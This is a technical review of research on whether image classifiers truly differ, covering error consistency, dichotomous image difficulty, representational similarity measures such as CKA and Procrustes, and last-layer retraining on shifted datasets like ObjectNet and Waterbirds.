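Two models can look alike simply because a test contains few images that could distinguish them. Meding and colleagues argue that ImageNet consists largely of images that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong, a pattern they call dichotomous data difficulty.

### Trivial and impossible images

Their 13 variants of ResNet-18 had a κ near 0.7 with one another, whatever the researchers changed. All 13 classified the same 48.2% of the ImageNet validation images correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly. If 13 models with 69% accuracy made errors independently, they would all be right on less than 1% of the images and all be wrong on practically none.

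These unanimous images account for most of the κ. Suppose two models with 69% accuracy match on all of them and are independent on the remaining 37.5% of images. Their results would match on about 81% of all images, compared with 57% by chance, so κ would be about 0.57.

The variants were all closely related, so Meding and colleagues repeated the count with 11 very different models, including vision transformers, self-supervised networks and a recurrent network. This time they counted an image as trivial if at most one model got it wrong, and impossible if at most one got it right. By that looser standard, 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% were impossible, leaving only 42.5% that could reveal much about how the models differ.

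When asked which images were trivial for networks and which were impossible, people were right about 81% of the time. This suggests that the difference in difficulty comes at least partly from the images, though people judged only the two extremes.

### Shared errors on shifted images

Meding and colleagues also question whether shifted sets reveal differences between models. They cite the study that introduced error consistency (κ), in which Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks on cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes. The κ values between networks on the three sets were, from lowest to highest, 0.48, 0.62 and 0.67. On all three sets, the networks were more consistent with one another than people were.

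Models could fail on many of the same images even when their architectures differed. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. On cue-conflict images, a ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system. People had a κ of only 0.331 with one another on the same images.

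Some of these values may understate how many errors the networks share. On the line drawings, accuracy ranged from 14% for ResNet-50 to 38% for DenseNet-201, and with that gap, κ between the two cannot exceed 0.42.

The evidence is limited, though. All 16 networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, so the comparison had no transformers or image-text models. On cue-conflict images, only the shape counted as correct, and the networks scored between 12% and 27%. Two networks that both missed the shape counted as agreeing, even if their answers differed. Meding and colleagues suggest only that shifted sets might have the same split into trivial and impossible images.

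### What filtering does to κ

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images from ImageNet, κ between many models fell towards zero. They concluded that the models do differ, and that the images on which the models agree had obscured their differences. But removing those images is bound to lower agreement between the models.

The effect is clearest with a pool of two equally accurate models. If we keep only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, observed agreement is 0. Because the models are equally accurate, each is right on half of these images, so expected agreement is 0.5 and κ is (0 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −1. This happens even if the models agreed on 99% of the original images.

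A larger pool weakens the effect. With 11 models and one exception allowed, every remaining image has at least two models on each side. The most uneven split is nine against two, in which 37 of the 55 pairs agree, or 67%. Average agreement on the remaining images therefore can't exceed 67%, however alike the models are. If the models are equally accurate, their average κ can't exceed about 0.35.

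Meding and colleagues reply that κ compares two models at a time, while the filter depends on the whole pool. This is a fair defence for any particular pair. Two identical networks in a pool of 11 would still have a κ of 1 after filtering, because the other nine would provide the disagreement the filter requires. But the filter limits the average κ, so a general fall in κ is partly built into the method.

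A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose difficulty varies smoothly, with no separate groups of trivial and impossible images. Suppose also that a model's chance of success on an image is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that models otherwise err independently. With eleven models, the same rule removes a third of the images.

| Images used | Models compared | κ |
|---|---|---|
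| All images | Any two | 0.33 |
| Images left after filtering | Two of the 11 that did the filtering | 0.09 |
| Images left after filtering | Two new models | 0.19 |

The fall from 0.33 to 0.19 is real, because the remaining images vary less in difficulty. The further fall to 0.09 comes only from testing models on images selected using their own results, much as ImageNet-A is biased against the ResNet-50 used to filter it.

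To check this, researchers could divide the models into two groups, use one to select the images, and measure κ only within the other, held-out group. The held-out group should include copies of one network trained from different seeds, as a baseline. If κ fell as far between these copies as between a ResNet and a transformer, the filter would mostly have kept images whose classification depends on random variation in training.

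### Predicting a shifted score from the mix of images

The difficulty view can also explain why accuracy drops on shifted sets, because they may contain more hard images. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 and three other sets with the same ten classes.

They trained several ResNets from different seeds and averaged the probabilities that the networks gave to each class. From these averages they calculated the entropy,

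s = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the average probability of class j. It is 0 if all the networks are certain of the same class, and about 2.3 if the probability is spread evenly over all ten. The confusion score of an image is this entropy averaged over the course of training. Calculating it doesn't require the correct label.

| | CIFAR-10 test set | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | CINIC-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
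| Mean confusion score | 0.357 | 0.550 | 0.538 | 0.640 |
| Average accuracy of ten networks | 83% | 71% | 69% | 57% |

To predict accuracy on a shifted set, Şimşek and colleagues sorted images into 40 groups by confusion score. They measured a model's accuracy in each group on familiar images, then averaged these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the shifted set. With only two groups, for example, a model might be right on 95% of easy images and 40% of hard ones. If the familiar set is 80% easy, the model scores 84% on it. If the shifted set is 50% easy, the model's predicted accuracy there is 67.5%, even though it is no worse at either kind of image.

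The method predicted the linear trend between familiar and shifted accuracy across hundreds of networks. It worked best on CIFAR-10.1 and worst on CINIC-10, which has the most label errors. The best predictions used the entropy after five rounds of training, while entropy from later rounds made the predictions too optimistic. The researchers found this by comparing predictions with the true scores, which require labels, so a tester with an unlabelled set couldn't be sure that five was the right number.

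The method doesn't account for some failures. The networks confidently labeled planes over the sea as ships and dogs with pointed ears as cats. These images had low confusion scores, so they were easy by this measure, yet the networks got them wrong for the same reason each time. A shifted set with many misleading cues like the sea or pointed ears would lower accuracy without containing more images that count as hard.

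This measure of difficulty also depends on which models are used. Fully connected networks made errors much more evenly across the groups and failed on many images that were easy for convolutional networks. Şimşek and colleagues attribute the difference to the convolutional filters. An image can therefore be easy because a network has a suitable inductive bias, so it is hard to treat difficulty and inductive bias as rival explanations.

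### How long people need to look

Measuring difficulty without networks avoids this circularity. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) used the time people need to recognise an object. They showed images from 50 household classes, half from ImageNet and half from ObjectNet, to 2,647 online participants. Each image appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern that interrupted processing. Participants then picked one of 50 class names. An image's difficulty was the shortest viewing time at which most participants got it right.

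After checks, 4,771 images remained across the two sets. People found the sets about equally hard, and most of the images were easy for them. Yet networks did much worse on ObjectNet, and for many of them the gap was widest on the images that people found hardest.

| Accuracy on images that most people first recognised at | 17 ms | 100 ms | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 94.4% | 85.2% | 64.7% |
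| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 80.3% | 62.9% | 27.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16), ImageNet | 98.8% | 97.4% | 80.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-L/16), ObjectNet | 96.6% | 84.9% | 44.9% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), ImageNet | 98.1% | 92.6% | 72.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), ObjectNet | 97.4% | 88.7% | 70.1% |

Within each set, every model in the table does worse on harder images, meaning those that people need longer to recognise. Difficulty also affects the gaps between models. The gap between ViT-L/16 and CLIP grows from less than a point on the easiest ObjectNet images to 25 points on the hardest, so a test made up mostly of easy images would hide that difference.

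But the mix of difficulty explains very little of the drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet. We can work out the group sizes from the published percentages, and the hardest group contains about 11% of the ImageNet images and 14% of the ObjectNet images. If we weight ResNet-50's accuracy in each ImageNet group by that group's share of ObjectNet, as in the CIFAR-10 study, its overall score falls by about one point. Its actual score on ObjectNet is about 23 points lower.

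This comparison is limited because Mayo and colleagues cropped every image around its object, which removed the clutter that Borji blamed for part of ObjectNet's difficulty. They also chose ObjectNet images in which the cropped object was centred and clear, but didn't select the ImageNet images this way. The full ObjectNet photographs may well be harder for people than ImageNet's.

Difficulty scores based on networks rate ObjectNet as much harder, but this only restates the networks' drop in accuracy. Difficulty for networks partly overlaps with difficulty for people. A ResNet-50 learned images later in training if people needed more time to recognize them, and smaller changes to those images were enough to fool it. But three such network measures together sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy.

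### More than one scale of difficulty

On the hardest ImageNet images, ViT-L/16 beats CLIP by eight points, but on the hardest ObjectNet images it trails by 25. If a single scale of difficulty decided every result, the same model should lead on both. Some of the reversal may come from the test procedure. Mayo and colleagues adapted every model except CLIP to the 50 classes, using ImageNet training and validation images. The ImageNet test images came from the same validation set, so if any were also used to adjust the weights, the adapted models' ImageNet scores are too high. That would not explain CLIP's lead on ObjectNet.

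Individual images can also become harder as models improve. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, plotted the chance of getting a single image right against a model's overall accuracy. Some images were easy even for poor models, some were too hard for the best ones, and on others success rose with overall accuracy. But on a substantial number, better models did worse over part of the range. For example, one photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Only the stronger models detected the ball, which led them to give an answer other than the expected one.

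Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 images from CINIC-10 on which more accurate models tend to do worse, and called the set CIFAR-10-Neg. As standard models' accuracy rose by 20 points on the CIFAR-10 test set, it fell by nearly 20 on CIFAR-10-Neg. Because the researchers picked the images for this property, the set can't be used to estimate how common such images are, but a single scale of difficulty cannot explain them.

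Their results on architecture partly support Meding and colleagues, because the share of images on which better models did worse was similar across architectures. But pretrained networks had far fewer such images than networks trained from random weights, even with the same architecture and overall accuracy.

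## Whether internal representations diverge or only the final classifier fails

The evidence so far consists mostly of the labels that models give, and a wrong label can come from either the internal representation or the final classifier. Disagreement between two networks can also come from either one. The networks may represent an upside-down mug differently, or they may represent it alike but have final classifiers that place the boundary between mugs and buckets differently.

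The final classifier, or readout, is a small part of a network, and developers can often retrain it in minutes. If readouts caused most of the disagreement on shifted images, the networks could have learned much the same features. Their disagreement would then be weak evidence about inductive bias, that is, about how architecture or objective had shaped those features.

### Comparing two networks' representations

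To compare two networks, researchers show both the same images and record the activations of a layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each unit (one entry in the representation). The columns don't correspond, since the fifth unit may respond to handles in one network and to grass in the other. Every similarity measure therefore allows some transformation of the tables and ignores any difference that the transformation can undo.

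Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, use three measures built on one formula. Each measure looks for the matrix A that minimises

‖Y − XA‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between Y and the transformed X. The score is then the correlation between Y and XA. Kapoor and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation, which means fitting A on four-fifths of the images and scoring it on the rest, five times over. The three measures differ only in which matrices they allow.

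| Measure | Allowed matrices | What it ignores | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mapping | Any | Rotation, stretching and any other linear change | One representation contains the other's information in linear form |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | AᵀA = I, which allows only rotations and reflections | The direction in which the whole cloud of images points | The images lie at similar distances from one another in both networks |
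| Unit matching | Permutations, which pair each unit with exactly one other | The order of the units | Individual units respond to the same things |

A linear map may work well in one direction and badly in the other, so Kapoor and colleagues average the two directions. When the layers have different numbers of units, Nx and Ny, one-to-one pairing is impossible, so they use soft matching, which spreads each unit's weight over several partners. The entries of the matching matrix A can't be negative, and each row must add up to 1/Nx and each column to 1/Ny.

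Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, takes another route and never matches units at all. It checks whether the two networks find the same pairs of images similar. Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, set out the steps. The first is to compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between the vectors of every two images. The second is to centre both tables so that each row and column averages zero, which gives K′ and L′. Then

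CKA = Σ K′ᵢⱼ L′ᵢⱼ / √(Σ K′ᵢⱼ² × Σ L′ᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of images. The result lies between 0 and 1. Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections and a change of overall scale, but it does not ignore uneven stretching.

Suppose a layer has two units. One is +1 for metal objects and −1 for wicker ones, and the other is +1 for tall objects and −1 for flat ones. The test set has one image of each combination. A second network rotates these vectors by 45 degrees, so both of its units mix material and height. Linear mapping, Procrustes and CKA still give a score of 1, but unit matching falls to 0.71. A third network keeps the units separate but triples the first unit's activation. Linear mapping still gives 1, but CKA falls to 0.78. These scores fall even though neither change destroys any information about the objects.

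Linear mapping is the measure most closely tied to the readout. If it fits perfectly, an image's vector y in the second network equals xA, where x is its vector in the first. A readout with weights w on the second network computes yw = xAw, so the first network could produce the same class scores with the weights Aw. Any disagreement between the two networks' labels must then come from their readouts. The linear fit can be perfect even when CKA or Procrustes scores are low, since both scores fall when one network stretches a feature.

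A linear transformation can make quite different networks look alike. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compares the tables of distances between images that various vision models produce. The correlation between two models' tables was typically between 0.2 and 0.5. The tables became much more similar after the researchers fitted a linear transformation to each model to predict which picture people choose as the odd one out. Some of that increase comes from the method itself, because fitting every model to the same human choices makes the models more alike and can suppress the features that distinguish them.

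### Two copies of one network drift apart

Kapoor and colleagues trained two copies each of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-19 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Comparing whole convolutional layers would have taken too much computing, so they kept only each filter's activation at the centre of the image. This could make two copies look less alike if they detect the same feature in slightly different places, but choosing a random position instead gave the same trends.

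On familiar images, two copies were most alike in their early layers, and their similarity declined with depth but stayed above 0.5. Compared with untrained networks, training raised the average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second. Procrustes scores were almost as high as linear ones, so the copies differed mostly by a rotation or reflection. Nearly all of the similarity appeared during the first pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a sign that the similarity comes more from the images and the architecture than from the final solution to the task.

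They then showed each pair the 17 shifted sets that Geirhos and colleagues assembled. Averaged over the sets, the early layers were about as closely aligned as on ImageNet, while the deeper layers were less aligned. In the deep layers, the two copies represented images more similarly on the sets they classified more accurately. The early layers showed almost no such relationship. Two copies of a self-supervised ResNet-50 also matched in the early layers and diverged in the deeper ones.

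This loss of alignment is hard to explain by a failure of the readout alone. If the shift had left the deep layers intact and only the final weights had failed, the two copies' deep layers should have stayed aligned while accuracy fell. However, a Procrustes score compares whole representations, and the readout may depend on only part of them. The copies could have drifted apart mainly in ways that don't affect the label.

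The experiment provides no evidence that different inductive biases caused the divergence, because the two networks in each pair had the same architecture, objective and optimiser. It is mainly useful for comparing models as a baseline for how much representations diverge between seeds. Two ResNets grow less alike on silhouettes, so only a larger drop in similarity between a ResNet and a vision transformer would suggest that their designs contributed. Kapoor and colleagues compared different architectures only on familiar images, where they found that layers at similar depths corresponded. Their tests on shifted images used only convolutional networks, each paired with another of the same architecture.

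The correlation with accuracy doesn't show that divergence causes errors either. Heavy noise can remove most of the information that identifies an object, which would lower accuracy and leave the deep layers with little in common to represent. The image sets also differ in size and variety, which can change a similarity score even if the networks behave as before. Kapoor and colleagues add that some similarity measures may miss subtle changes that matter for a task. They cite *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), which compared nine similarity measures with ten measures of behaviour in 19 vision models.

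Gondhalekar and colleagues found that the layers of a single network can become more alike when it fails on shifted data. They studied convolutional networks that estimate properties of the universe, such as its density of matter, from simulated maps. When a network trained on gas temperature maps from one simulation was tested on maps from another, its R² for the density of matter (1 for perfect estimates) fell from 0.99 to 0.16. CKA between its layers rose on the unfamiliar maps, so later layers were adding little to what earlier ones had computed. A second network, trained on maps of total matter, kept its R² of 0.99 on the other simulation, and its layers remained distinct.

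This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just two cases and the visible shift was smaller in the one that succeeded. But it does indicate that processing can go wrong well before the last layer. High similarity is also not always a good sign, since here the layers of the failing network looked most alike.

### Whether the order of similarities survives

Even if a shift changes every network's representations, the networks most alike on familiar images may still be the most alike on unfamiliar ones. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) found that the similarity of two models changed on shifted images and on small parts of the training distribution, such as a single class. But if model A was more similar to model B than model C was, that usually remained true on what they call reasonable data sets.

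Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested the idea on a larger scale. They calculated linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image collections, then correlated these similarities between every two collections. The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ranking of pairs by similarity carries over fairly well but far from perfectly.

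These results are compatible with the divergence Kapoor and colleagues observed. If three pairs of networks have similarity scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on familiar images and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 on shifted ones, every pair is much less alike on the shifted images, yet the correlation between the two lists is 1. Brown and colleagues also report that the scores themselves change.

A stable ranking has the same drawback for the inductive-bias reading as the agreement line of Baek and colleagues, because a shifted set adds little if familiar images already show which networks are most alike. However, the ranking carried over best among self-supervised models and worst between models trained on class labels and models trained on images with text, so shifted images might reveal more about pairs of that last kind. Most of the 23 collections differ from ImageNet in subject matter, such as flowers, aircraft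 or tissue samples, so they test whether similarity carries over to other classes more than whether it holds when pose or background changes.

Ciernik and colleagues also checked whether models with similar representations have similar accuracy. They usually did on datasets confined to one kind of object. On ImageNet the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports that some networks trained on CIFAR-10 also performed about equally well despite substantially different representations. Two models with the same accuracy on unshifted images may therefore already represent those images differently.

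All these scores average over many images, so they can hide a few that two networks represent very differently. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) investigates whether one model's representation of a single image can predict how much other models will differ on it.

### A test on classes that ImageNet lacks

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever their objectives or types of data. An informal online experiment used ImageNet-O to repeat Huh and colleagues' analysis of image classifiers. It reported that the models' alignment scores were still correlated on ImageNet-O, but not on randomly generated images, and concluded that the hypothesis holds outside the training distribution.

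That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. As the three made-up pairs illustrate, scores can be perfectly correlated even when all of them have dropped sharply. ImageNet-O also consists of ordinary photographs, so networks may respond alike to edges, fur or sky even if they identify the object differently. Because its classes lie outside ImageNet's 1,000, the test can't show whether alignment is related to correct recognition. It also doesn't compare the models with copies trained from other seeds.

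*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) examined unfamiliar classes in more detail, using microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns. Networks trained on ImageNet responded much less uniformly to images within each of these groups than to images within a familiar class, and their labels were scattered over many unrelated classes. Both the internal representations and the labels were inconsistent, as one might expect when a network has never learned the concept. The same may not be true for a familiar object in an odd pose, such as a mug.

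### Retraining ResNet-152's readout on ObjectNet

A more direct test is to fit a linear probe on shifted images. Barbu and colleagues did this by retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152, in the one experiment for which they set aside ObjectNet's licence.

| ObjectNet images used per class | Accuracy on the 113 shared classes | Accuracy on all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
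| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

On the shared classes, the new readout raised accuracy by 21 points, about half of the 40 to 45 points that classifiers lost between ImageNet and ObjectNet. The weights below the last layer stayed the same, so the representation must have contained useful information that the old readout did not use correctly.

Some of the gain may come simply from having fewer possible wrong answers, if the first test allowed all 1,000 of the original readout's outputs and the retrained readout had only 113. A new readout can also learn regularities peculiar to ObjectNet, such as the look of phone photographs or the kinds of pitcher workers tended to own. Training a new readout on ImageNet images of the same 113 classes and testing it on ObjectNet would show how much of the gain comes from the shorter list.

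Barbu and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment, stressing how little the retraining had helped. They cite a survey of 11 other image collections, in which training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points, compared with ten points on ObjectNet. They take this as confirmation that ObjectNet is hard because of its random rooms, poses and viewpoints, not because of some quirk that a network could learn from a few examples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the survey's baseline seems to have been a readout fitted on one image per class, whereas ObjectNet's was a readout trained on all of ImageNet and so had less room to improve.

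Even with 64 training images per class, the new readout misclassified half the test photographs. The representation may lack the necessary information, or may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The readout may also have had too few examples, since 64 images for each of 113 classes make only 7,232. But going from 16 to 64 images per class raised accuracy by just five points on the shared classes and three on the full set, so a shortage of examples is probably not the whole explanation. Clutter may also contribute, because when a photograph shows several objects, nothing tells the readout which one the label refers to.

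A 50% score is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy the representation could support. A useful comparison would be a readout fitted on 64 ImageNet images per class and tested on ImageNet. If that readout scored 70%, the 20-point gap would be better evidence that ObjectNet's poses and backgrounds had damaged the representation itself.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the images used to fit it. Many published ObjectNet scores, such as those in *DINOv3*, come from probes fitted on ImageNet, and weights fitted to ordinary photographs may not transfer to ObjectNet. For example, fitting a new readout on ImageNet lowered CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet without changing its representation. Two models can therefore differ in accuracy on a shifted set purely because of how their readouts were fitted.

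### Information that the readout overrules

A network's internal representation may contain the right cue even when the final classifier gives more weight to a misleading one. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied this with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, only 240 of 4,795 images show a bird against the wrong background, so a network can do well by relying on the background.

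The networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one of several versions of the data. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, and its accuracy on the harder type of bird against a plain grey background.

| Background in the training images | Worst accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst accuracy, on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
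| Matches the bird in 95% of images | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Always matches the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained only on matching backgrounds did badly when the backgrounds were swapped. It had evidently still learned about the birds, because it recognised them on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network that had seen only such images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a class score is approximately the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. If the bird added 2 points to the score for "waterbird" and a forest took away 3, the network would answer "landbird" even though it had registered the bird correctly. Retraining the last layer on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated reduces the weight of the background. The researchers report that this greatly improves accuracy on the combination of bird and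 background that the network handles worst.

The last row of the table complicates this explanation. A network trained on grey backgrounds couldn't have learned from those images to associate water with waterbirds, but it also lost about 20 points when tested on images with backgrounds. Unfamiliar surroundings can hurt performance even if the network hasn't learned to rely on them, which fits what Borji found about clutter in ObjectNet.

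Because these networks began with ImageNet weights, their representation of birds may have come from that earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment, which trained small ResNets on images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn. The bottom half showed something harder, either a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The label always followed the bottom half, but in some versions the top digit also matched the label in every training image. Networks trained on those versions relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on at least one mismatched combination.

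A new readout, fitted on the frozen representation with balanced examples, then recovered the bottom half with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. When the top half matched in only 95% or 99% of training images, the new readout succeeded on all three tasks and came close to the best achievable accuracy. A network can thus misclassify every image of some kind and still represent the information needed to classify them correctly. But if the easy cue is perfect and the harder one is difficult enough, the network may never properly learn the harder one, and a new readout can't recover it.

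Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer of large ImageNet models also reduces their reliance on texture and background. Two networks with different shape shares on the cue-conflict images might therefore contain similar information about shape and differ mostly in how heavily their last layers weight it. The architecture or training objective could still have caused that difference in weighting, so it might count as an effect of inductive bias, though a shallower one than learning different features.

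Retraining the readout doesn't always remove the problem. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied the method to realistic medical data. Retraining could improve accuracy on the groups the models handled worst, but they remained susceptible to misleading cues. For instance, if a single feature responds to both a lesion and the ink mark around it, a linear readout can't reduce the weight on one without also reducing it on the other.

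### Separating the two explanations

Readout failure is the better-supported explanation where researchers have changed only the readout, as with the 21 points recovered on ObjectNet, CLIP's loss of accuracy there, and the coats and dresses. The divergence of deep layers between copies of one network suggests a change in the representation, as do the cars and trucks that no new readout could recover. The half of ObjectNet that ResNet-152 still got wrong fits either explanation. So do the stable similarity rankings, because networks can keep their order whether or not their readouts work on the new images. On ObjectNet, both faults probably contribute, but nobody has measured their proportions well.

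These experiments don't show why two architectures disagree, because retraining one network's readout gives no information about another's. To test this, researchers could take a ResNet and a transformer of similar accuracy, fit new readouts for both on the same half of a shifted set, and measure κ on the other half before and after. Suppose κ starts at 0.40 for this mixed pair and 0.60 for two ResNets with different seeds. If new readouts bring the mixed pair up to the level of the two ResNets, with accuracies still matched, the extra disagreement came from the readouts. If a gap of 0.20 remains, the two architectures probably represent the images differently, at least in the information a linear readout can use. ObjectNet's licence forbids fitting readouts on its photographs, so the experiment would need permission or a newly collected set.

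## Whether similarity scores from different image sets can be compared

Kapoor and colleagues found that the deep layers of two copies of a network had lower similarity scores on silhouettes and other shifted images than on ImageNet. A similarity score depends on the images as well as the networks, so the lower scores can't show on their own that the shift made the copies differ more.

What the images show can also alter the score. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), using brain recordings from macaques, found that the scale of its similarity measure differed between classes of images. ImageNet has many animals and ObjectNet has none, so their scores could differ even if ObjectNet showed every object in its usual orientation.

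Sometimes the similarity score on familiar images is misleadingly high. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* warns that models may rely to different extents on features that occur together in the test images. Suppose one network represents kettles by their shape and another by the kitchen around them. They will score as more similar on ImageNet, where kettles tend to appear in kitchens, than on ObjectNet. The lower ObjectNet score reflects a difference that already existed between the networks but didn't show in their ImageNet score.

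### Images with similar pixels

Two photographs taken in thick fog have similar pixels, and most networks will represent them similarly in their early layers. CKA measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of images as similar, so the similar pixels raise the score even if the networks have little else in common. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed how strong this effect can be. They made two effectively random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a ResNet-18. On 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. An intact ResNet-18 and a version of it adapted to CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they surely have more in common.

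Similarity that comes from the pixels can distort a comparison between image sets. Suppose each network's table of similarities between images is the sum of a part that comes from the pixels, which is the same for both networks, and a part of its own, and that the two networks' own parts are unrelated. If the pixel part is three times as large as the other, the tables have a correlation of 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9. On another image set, where the two parts are equally large, the correlation is only 0.5, even though the networks' own parts are no less related than before.

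To correct for this, Cui and colleagues calculate the same kind of table from the raw pixels, K₀, and subtract a multiple of it from each network's table K:

corrected K = K − αK₀.

They choose α by least squares, so that the pixels account for as much of K as possible, and then compute CKA from the corrected tables. In the made-up case, this would give 0 on both image sets. In the ResNet experiment, the random pair fell to 0.43 and the other pair to 0.72, which restores the expected order.

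The correction makes a bigger relative difference on shifted data, but it doesn't make the scores reliable there. Cui and colleagues made six versions of a ResNet-18 with increasing amounts of noise in their weights, so they knew how close each should be to the original. They checked how often CKA could reliably distinguish one version from the next. It succeeded in 65% of cases when all the images came from the same source, but in only 18% when they came from 19 differently distorted versions of CIFAR-10. The correction raised these figures to 80% and 29%, relative gains of 23% and about 60%. Even with the correction, changing the images usually moved the score enough to hide real differences between networks.

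The method works poorly in deep layers. Cui and colleagues used the corrected score to tell pairs of trained networks from random ones, and it worked for every pair in the first four of eight blocks of layers but for almost none after that. Similar pixels may partly explain why Kapoor and colleagues found early layers so stable across image sets, though they used measures other than CKA. Pixel similarity is less likely to explain the changes in the deep layers.

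Subtracting the part of the similarity score that comes from pixels can remove too much, since photographs of bananas have similar pixels partly because they all show bananas. Reporting the score with and without this correction is safer.

### Wide networks, small image sets and the best of many layers

Similarity scores can also be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the expected CKA of two unrelated representations grows with d/n, where d is the number of entries in each representation and n the number of images. If all the entries are independent random numbers, it works out at about

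d / (n + d).

A ResNet-50's final representation has 2,048 entries. By this formula, two unrelated representations of that size would score 0.04 by chance on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 0.10 on the 18,574 ObjectNet images of shared classes, and 0.67 on a sample of 1,000. Real representations have lower chance scores because their entries are correlated and they vary in fewer independent directions. A shift in the images can change the number of those directions, so two image sets of equal size can still have different chance scores.

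Network depth also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 layer pairs and two 50-layer networks have 2,500, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues list the study by Kapoor and colleagues among those that summarise scores this way. Testing the same two networks on different images doesn't change the number of layer pairs, so depth matters more when researchers compare a pair of ResNets with a mixed pair.

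Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test:

1. Compute the score as usual.
2. Shuffle the images for one network only, so that its representation of a mug might be matched with the other network's representation of a chair. Recompute the score.
3. Repeat the shuffle, 200 times in their experiments, to get a null distribution, meaning the range of scores that arise without any real correspondence.
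4. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed.

For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is then

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. If the researchers report the best of many layer pairs, they apply each shuffle to all the layers and record the best match again, so that the null distribution includes the effect of picking the winner.

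Calibration can reverse a comparison. Suppose two networks score 0.55 on a large set of familiar images, where τ is 0.10, and 0.60 on a small shifted set, where τ is 0.50. Judged by the raw scores, the networks seem slightly more alike on the shifted images. After calibration, the scores are 0.50 on the familiar images and 0.20 on the shifted ones, so the networks seem less alike on the shifted images.

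However, calibration does not remove the effect of similar pixels. Shuffling also breaks the match between the pixels the two networks received, so two random networks that both preserve pixel similarity would still score well above the threshold. A careful comparison therefore needs both the pixel correction and the permutation test.

### Which signs of convergence survive

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the convergence that Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. They compared 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. When they used Procrustes distance instead of CKA, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39.

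Calibration affected scores based on nearest neighbours much less. For each item, mutual nearest-neighbour agreement measures the share of the k most similar items that two models have in common. With k = 10 and 1,024 items, chance agreement is about 1%, however wide the networks are. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them.

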